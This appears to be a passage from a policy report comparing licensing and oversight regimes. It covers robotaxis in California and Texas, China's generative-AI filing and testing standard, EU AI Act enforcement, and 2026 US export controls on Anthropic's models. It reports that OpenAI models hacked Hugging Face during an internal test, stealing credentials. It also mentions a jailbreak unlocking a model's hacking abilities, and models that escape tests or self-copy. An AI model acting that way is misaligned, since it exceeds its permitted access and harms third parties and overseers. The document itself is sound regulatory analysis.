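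These penalties come to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the business since 2016 (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). A company of that size could have treated the fines as a minor expense, but it could not pay to avoid the suspension.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand (Fortune, 2024). It did not blame the permit suspension, but the suspension had kept Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads while Waymo continued to operate there. That probably made it harder for Cruise to catch up with its competitors.

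### Waymo and the freeway ban

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 because its cars were driving into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to change their software. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" and that the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. The public did not learn of the order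 until 17 November.

The ban applies only in California, but Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars still run on ordinary streets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond correctly.

Waymo also recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, after several had passed school buses with their stop signs out. Carscoops reported in November 2026 that the company had issued two recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

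Waymo has evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November. The company also claims 95% fewer serious crashes (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo made the comparison itself, using a benchmark for crashes per mile built from human drivers' crash records in the places where it operates. Part of that benchmark is estimated, because people do not report every minor crash.

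A moderate error in the benchmark would not reverse an 82% difference. Outside evidence also supports the narrower claim that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, which the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found by analysing federal data. Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes recorded on California's public dashboard in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), but Waymo is by far the largest operator, and this raw count includes crashes that other drivers caused.

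The DMV could accept Waymo's overall figures and still be right to ban it from freeways. Freeway service ran for only about six months of the period Waymo studied, so the average mostly reflects other roads. It is weak evidence of how a car behaves at 65 miles per hour when construction workers are standing in its lane. The DMV acted even though nobody was hurt in the November incidents.

### Texas and Arizona

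Texas has let driverless cars on its roads since 2017. Companies had to meet conditions such as registration, insurance and a data recorder, but did not need prior permission. Under a 2025 law, SB 2807, companies running commercial services had to have an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) by 28 May 2026. Running a driverless service without one is now a misdemeanour, according to BillTrack50.

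An applicant in Texas mostly certifies its own compliance. It must certify, among other things, that its vehicles obey traffic law, carry insurance and can reach a safe state if the system fails (TxDMV, 2026). It must also give the state a plan telling emergency crews how to deal with the cars. The larger change is the state's new power to restrict or revoke an authorization. Since June the public has been able to submit complaints about serious safety concerns, which could prompt TxDMV to act.

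| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for paid driverless rides | One permit from the DMV, another from the CPUC | One authorization from TxDMV |
| Evidence of safety | Test miles, crash data and a safety case that officials review | The company's own certification |
| What the state learns afterwards | Crash reports, quarterly mileage and stoppages, police notices | Public complaints, and recorder data after a crash |
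| Who can stop the service | Either agency | TxDMV |

In Texas, Tesla certified its own software as "Level 4", meaning that a car can drive itself in at least some conditions without a person ready to take over. Tesla Mag's *Tesla autorisé à opérer des robotaxis sans conducteur au Texas* (2026), from an enthusiast site, points out that nobody independent validated this, and that Tesla had long told regulators that most of its cars needed constant human supervision. Tesla had 42 vehicles in the Texas scheme in May. In September it launched its Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, in Austin, and the federal safety regulator opened an investigation a day later.

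As of early 2026, Tesla's ride service in California still used human drivers to supervise its driver-assistance software. California's requirements are a likely reason, since a service with a driver does not need the driverless permits. This also raises the question of where the state's rules should begin. The CPUC (2025) has opened a proceeding that covers driver-assistance systems in passenger services.

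Arizona has also required little. From 2018, a company could run driverless cars there once it had told the state in writing that the cars met certain conditions. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018. California took longer to act against Cruise, although Cruise had kept officials from seeing the worst part of the accident. A state can evidently stop a dangerous service without an elaborate permit system, but California's system gives officials more chances to notice a danger before someone dies.

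No published study appears to compare the safety of driverless cars under these different regimes. Federal crash reports cover every state, but calculating a crash rate also requires the miles driven, and the duties Texas lists for operators do not include reporting mileage. Even with that figure, a comparison would be hard to interpret, because roads and weather differ and because Waymo has little reason to leave a known flaw in its Austin cars after California has made it fix the same flaw in San Francisco. The nationwide freeway pause suggests that people in Texas and Arizona already benefit from oversight that California funds.

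### What would carry over to general-purpose models

A company that needs a permit has to persuade the regulator that a danger has passed. The DMV acted five days after Waymo's second November incident, and Waymo must now prove that its repairs work. By contrast, California sued OpenAI almost four months after the company disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and the state has to persuade a judge before it can force any change. A permit system for frontier models could also put the burden of proof on the developer.

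Partial restrictions would also be useful, because a regulator that can only shut a company down may hesitate to act when most of the company's service is safe and popular. The DMV could ban Waymo from freeways while letting it operate elsewhere. A regulator of general-purpose models might similarly stop a developer from offering autonomous hacking agents but let people keep using the same model to write letters.

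In both fields, copies of the same software tend to fail together, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. Three Waymo cars drove into the same work zone on the same night. Tesla (2026), a competitor, says in a filing that a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 stopped Waymo vehicles. A flaw in a widely used AI model can likewise affect every customer at once.

The DMV has an easier job than a regulator of frontier models would. Traffic law sets out what a car should do when police slow the traffic, and a camera can show whether it did. No comparable code exists for a model that answers questions about biology, writes software and gives medical advice. Road harm is also local and countable. Officials can divide crashes by miles driven to see whether the rate is rising, but they can't count the attacks a model helped someone plan if nobody has traced them to the model.

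The DMV's method of learning from small failures would also work badly for catastrophes. Waymo's cars entered work zones more than a dozen times before the June recall, and nobody died. An AI model might also cause minor incidents first, or its first serious failure might be the catastrophe. Officials also cannot always withdraw a dangerous model. They can order a fleet of cars off the road, but once a developer has published a model's weights, people can keep running their copies.

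These permits cover only driving on public roads, so Waymo can train its software in simulation or test it on a private track without one. Some have proposed a frontier licence modelled on aircraft certification, which could begin earlier, with a model's design. Rules closer to those for cars would require a permit for any test in which an AI agent can reach the public internet. But OpenAI probably would not have applied for one before the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, because it believed the test was isolated, like a car on a private track.

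## China and the European Union: filing before launch, and duties without permission

In China, a company must file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before offering it to the public, and in practice must wait until officials are satisfied. The European Union (EU) requires no approval, but its AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models report them to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and manage their dangers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that fails to do so, or order its model off the market.

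### Which Chinese services must file

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the main rules in July 2023, which took effect that August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces them in English. The rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator.

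Officials generally apply that phrase to any chatbot or image generator that the public can use, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, whose pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. So although the phrase seems to exempt many services, the final version may be no more lenient in practice than an earlier draft, which would have required an assessment of every generative AI service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023).

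The measures do not cover companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese company could train the most capable model in the world and let its own engineers use it without filing under these rules. Filing is a condition of offering a model to the public, much as Waymo's permits are a condition of using public roads.

Once a service is running, its provider must stop any illegal content it finds, retrain the model to prevent more, and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can make the provider explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

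### How a filing works

China already had a registry for algorithms. Under rules from 2022, companies had to register algorithms that recommend content within ten working days *after* launching them, so officials could not have used the registry to hold back a launch. The 2023 measures refer to the same registry, but the CAC built a second and much stricter procedure for generative AI alongside it. A guide by the law firm Fangda Partners, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, confirms that generative AI products still need both filings. Bit Wise's interviews suggest that a typical case goes like this:

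1. The company files its algorithm with the central CAC, which is largely a formality.
2. It sends the provincial office a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives officials test accounts so that they, or possibly contractors, can try the model before launch.
4. If they are unhappy with the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
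5. The CAC adds the service to its published list.

The details varied between provinces and changed from month to month, and the lawyers sometimes contradicted each other.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan's view, at least for companies that launch their own models. The practice is clearly de facto licensing, because the written rule requires only an assessment and a filing.

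Zhang's description better fits companies that build an app on somebody else's filed model, which only have to register the app with the local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 apps or features the simpler registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each app must display the name of the model it uses and its filing number.

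The CAC has been accepting filings at a faster rate. It had accepted 190 by August 2024, and it accepted another 133 in September and October 2026 alone. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up and might reserve the full procedure for riskier models. Officials may have hired more testers since then, or they may be testing each model less thoroughly, and the published totals don't show which.

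### What the test measures

A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how companies should test their models. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks that a model's answers must avoid. The developer writes its own test questions, must update them at least monthly, and tests the model on random samples.

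| Type of question | Smallest permitted question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people, 1,000 by software or similar means | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

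A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 general questions and still pass. The last test stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. It must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

A company must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items sampled from the filtered data, at least 96% must be acceptable.

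Much of this concerns politics. The first category of risk is content that violates "socialist core values", which includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and encouraging separatism. The category also covers terrorism, violence and pornography, which many countries restrict. The second category is discrimination. The standard requires at least 50 general questions on each of the 17 risks in these two categories, and at least 20 on each of the other risks. The test questions that a model should refuse have to cover only these 17 risks.

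The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, hacking or a model that escapes its developer's control. An official could object to a recipe for a virus as a danger to national security, but a developer can meet the standard without testing whether its model will provide one. A technical document from February 2024 told developers to pay attention to self-replication, deception, malware and biological weapons. Bit Wise notes in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* that the draft standard released three months later dropped this reference.

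The standard is formally a recommendation, and developers almost always run its tests themselves. They may also be able to conceal unlawful training data. But officials then run their own tests, and provincial offices often expect better scores. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 general questions instead of 2,000 and to aim for a refusal rate of 97%.

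Chinese officials can access a model before launch, but they mainly check what it will say. They could use the same test accounts to check for dangerous capabilities, and could presumably delay a filing over the results without a new statute. That would be a more useful starting point for a government worried about catastrophic risks than anything in American law.

### Refusals and removals

The CAC publishes the filings it accepts but not the ones it turns down. According to one of Bit Wise's lawyers, a company cannot really fail, because it can keep changing its model and trying again until it is accepted. The Chinese news site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed a filing. Officials had not necessarily rejected the rest, because 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have planned to launch them.

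A system without formal refusals is convenient for officials because they don't have to give reasons, and a company that has spent eight months adjusting its model has no decision to appeal.

Under the measures, officials can also issue warnings about services that are already running, order corrections and, if the company refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. As with Cruise, the threat of suspension matters more than the fines. Since amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, the most serious violations of that law can bring fines of up to 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million) for a company and 1 million for an individual, according to Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime*.

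The clearest examples of removals come from 2025, when the CAC ran a national campaign against AI misuse, including unfiled models. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that platforms in Shanghai had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline under official guidance by June. The city's regulator also summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, a chatbot app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content.

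Filing does not guarantee that a company follows the rules afterwards. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security published the results of that year's inspections of filed and registered services. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data, according to *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The bureau said that filing was an entry procedure and not proof of safety. It also complained that most operators focused on stopping models from saying the wrong thing and neglected security. The entry test encourages this focus by rewarding it.

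### What changed in China in 2026

In July, China brought in new rules on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, sees them as a shift from broad principles to detailed requirements based on risk. The rules for human-like services took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in interim measures for the administration of humanised interactive services*. One such service completed a filing in September or October.

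In July, the CAC also consulted on a revision of its general rules for internet services. The draft would require AI training data to conform to socialist core values, according to UDN's *大陸修網路信息管理辦法 言論、帳號、AI全面納管*.

The proposal with most bearing on frontier models came from two other ministries. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, lists three tests for a frontier model, any one of which would bring its weights and source code under the controls:

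- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- Its training took at least 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in California's SB 53.
- It ranks in the top ten of a recognised leaderboard.

A company would need a licence to export such a model. The draft would ban exports of some systems altogether, including those that are very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying themselves. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

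The filing test does not cover these dangers. But the draft controls only what leaves China, so a company could still build such a system and use it there. The export controls also have large gaps. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain and promises streamlined licences for open-source models. Foreign customers could also keep using a restricted model through an app or programming interface, because the controls would not cover that kind of access.

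The draft does not appear to have taken effect by early December, but its requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies in advance applied at once. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls this unprecedented for a draft. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement. Registration and approval often differ little in China, and The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) describes the result as an approval, although the post it quotes, from an account linked to state television, refers to registration.

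### What the EU requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The developer must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding the threshold, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. This power partly answers the objection Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrated with o1-mini.

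Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission has in mind: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The first four are also the categories in which OpenAI promised to rate its models.

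#### Notice and a local representative

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers usually plan a training run's computation in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends, and the Commission could hear about a powerful model months before its launch. But the notice only registers the model, and the developer can launch it without waiting for a reply.

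A developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a model there, unless the model is open-source and has no systemic risk. The representative keeps the model's documentation for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Commission why. This gives officials somebody within reach of European law, and a developer that hides problems from its representative risks being reported.

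#### The code of practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice gives developers a more detailed way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The social network X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

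Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signing also has a drawback for companies, because it gives officials specific promises to check. For example, the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk ratings could interest the Commission as well as California, because OpenAI made that promise partly to follow this code.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

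The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now works through its AI Office, which can:

- demand documents and other information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself, if the answers are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk;
- order the developer to comply or to reduce a risk;
- restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

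The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.2 billion, far above the maximum under California's SB 53.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission may evaluate a model before its release. But a developer can launch without waiting for an evaluation, and the Commission has to find a problem before it can impose restrictions. In China, a company has to satisfy officials before it can launch.

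So far the Commission appears to have used only the first power. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received it, but Henna Virkkunen, one of its vice-presidents, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

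That is a reasonable start for four months, but the Commission is short of staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Commission and national authorities (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). Even with their help, the unit could closely examine only a few models at a time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that officials should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

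### Must developers report accidents in internal tests?

The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, days before the Commission gained its powers. It showed that the AI Act is unclear about whether developers must report such accidents.

The argument against a duty to report relies on a clause that excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company that has never offered a model in the EU can argue that nothing the model does in a test concerns the Commission. The clause makes an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it does not fit well with agents that were supposed to stay inside the laboratory.

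The argument for a duty is that the Act expects developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including risks from its development. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission considered a model's life to begin with its main training run. The code of practice also asks signatories to report serious incidents throughout that life.

The second reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a model that escapes during a test can do as much damage as one that escapes after launch. The first is closer to the wording of the exclusion, and guidelines cannot override the Act, so a court might side with a developer that had kept its model entirely private. OpenAI would have a weaker case, because GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, was already available in preview.

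What counts as serious is also open to dispute. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Stealing credentials and copying private code may not qualify. The code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories should report within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI has signed it, so it would struggle to argue that the attack was too minor to report. But the deadline, like California's, starts only on discovery.

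China's filing rules would not have covered such a test either, because they exempt internal use. Its general cybersecurity rules might have led the victim to report sooner, because since late 2025 most companies have had four hours to tell the provincial regulator about a sufficiently serious incident on their networks.

### Whom the regulators answer to

A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts, which can annul the decision and cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The European Parliament can question commissioners in public and can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, though dismissal is far too drastic a response to a mistake about one AI model. Journalists can report on all of this, and campaigners can publish letters urging the Commission to be tougher.

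Ordinary people have less influence over how the Commission treats model developers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the Commission's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties on general-purpose models. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel, and people who work with the developer can report it anonymously. Citizens who are worried about a model but belong to neither group can write to a member of parliament.

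The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Nearly all the leading developers outside China are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could start a trade dispute. That may make officials reluctant to use their full powers.

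The CAC answers mainly to the Chinese Communist Party. Its website carries the names of both a state agency and the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* identifies that office as a Party body and a principal drafter of the amendments to the Cybersecurity Law. The amended law requires cybersecurity work to follow the Party's leadership. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* explains that this provision came from legislators who wanted the law to reflect President Xi Jinping's vision more clearly. The legislature is therefore unlikely to investigate the regulator on the public's behalf.

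Chinese companies can sue government agencies, but the courts are also under Party leadership, and a developer whose filing is still pending has little to challenge in court. The press is no substitute for the courts, and outsiders learn about inspections and approvals largely from official announcements or from lawyers who speak to researchers anonymously. Users can complain about a chatbot, but their complaints go to the same authorities.

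This matters for safety as well as free speech. If Chinese officials let a dangerous model through because its developer was important to the economy, the public would probably never learn that anyone had objected. If the Commission ignored a dangerous model to avoid a quarrel with Washington, members of parliament and reporters could at least ask why, though they could not easily force it to act.

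## The June 2026 export licence on Anthropic's models, and approval without a statute

Chinese officials turned a filing duty into a de facto licence by making companies wait. American officials got a similar result in 2026, although they had no filing duty to use and Congress had passed no law giving anyone the power to approve AI models. In June the Commerce Department used export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI held back a model at the government's request.

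### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The final text directed officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

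Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and would choose those partners with officials.

Under the order, nothing in that section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applied only to that section. Another clause preserved the powers that agencies already had under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

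Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. At 5:21pm on 12 June it received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026), so it turned both models off for everyone. Fable 5 had been on the market for a little over three days, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*.

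The government was apparently concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that another American company had warned senior officials about it. Researchers had supposedly used the jailbreak to reach the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

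Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a much milder account. The company said that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic also said the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

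On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the 18-day-old licence requirement for both models.

Anthropic changed its product and made promises in return. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Fable 5 came back with new classifiers (programs that screen requests) to block more cybersecurity tasks. Some routine coding requests would go to an older model. Anthropic also promised the government access to models and safeguards before release, information on jailbreaks and misuse, and resources for joint research. It is unclear which of these changes persuaded officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although no law required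 the department's approval.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The department's export rules mostly apply to everyone. It regularly uses such letters to stop American firms from supplying chips or chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, applied to every foreign person.

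That breadth fits poorly with the rule the letter cited, which concerns items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Under the letter, even a Canadian accountant using Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet needed a licence. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The department relied on the idea of a deemed export to restrict foreigners inside the United States. If a company in California gives controlled source code to a French engineer in the next office, the law can treat this as sending the code to France. But the rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a chatbot involves one, because the user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or code.

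The department's past advice supports these doubts. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it issued opinions that the export rules don't cover remote use of cloud software, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the department's website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill would hardly be needed if the department already had that power. China's draft export controls likewise leave out remote use.

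The best reply is that remote users can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival company sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, the form a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. By analogy, the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't turn every conversation with a chatbot into an export. The department would have had a better case against particular companies that it suspected of distilling Fable 5.

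The department also had a stronger case over any foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since that access probably counts as a release. It would still have had to show that the weights were a controlled technology, and in May 2025 it had announced that it would scrap a Biden-era rule controlling them.

#### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion mainly argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded the department's powers under export law and other statutes.

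Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic, which had far more at stake, was not a party and does not appear to have challenged the export order in court. As a result, no judge decided whether the order was lawful, and the department could still send the same kind of letter to another developer.

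### What other developers did next

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days after the limited launch.

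OpenAI does not appear to have received an export letter, but a developer might cooperate without one. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignore the executive order's voluntary path, and that companies now know this (S&P Global, 2026). A developer deciding whether to volunteer would reasonably take that as a threat.

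Google also gave the government early access to a model in July, and OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review before its September release. Altman called the review process "productive".

The reviews focus on releases, so they are less able to prevent accidents that start in internal testing. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, began in an internal test in the same month officials cleared GPT-5.6.

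The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1. There is a reasonable security argument for letting American officials protect their own systems first. But a second public body, with experienced testers and no power over American companies, may then see a dangerous model later or not at all.

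### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August they briefed a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told them the text would not be public. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports an objection from industry that companies outside the meeting may not volunteer for a process they know so little about.

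Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from anonymous sources. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several offices take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

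The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious gap, because review before release is most useful for these models. Officials had Fable 5 switched off after its release, but they cannot do the same with an open model.

#### The attempt to get it released

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that officials now choose which companies can release products, and which customers get them first, without oversight from Congress or the public.

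The government first handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of interest blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of what it withheld:

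- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government identified as the record dealing with its legal authority;
- 28 emails and letters to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

The government had not published the framework by early November and does not appear to have done so since.

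One reason given for secrecy is that disclosure could gravely damage national security. That is plausible for the hacking tests, because publishing a threshold might help a developer stay just below it, but less plausible for the whole framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official responded to a question about publication by saying that the government does not have to "broadcast" things merely because they are unclassified, which suggests that at least some of the text was unclassified then. Officials could publish the review procedure, the deadlines and the grounds for delaying a model while keeping the test questions classified.

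The emails listed in the index begin on 25 June, five weeks before officials finished the framework, so the government was already clearing developers' early customers without agreed rules.

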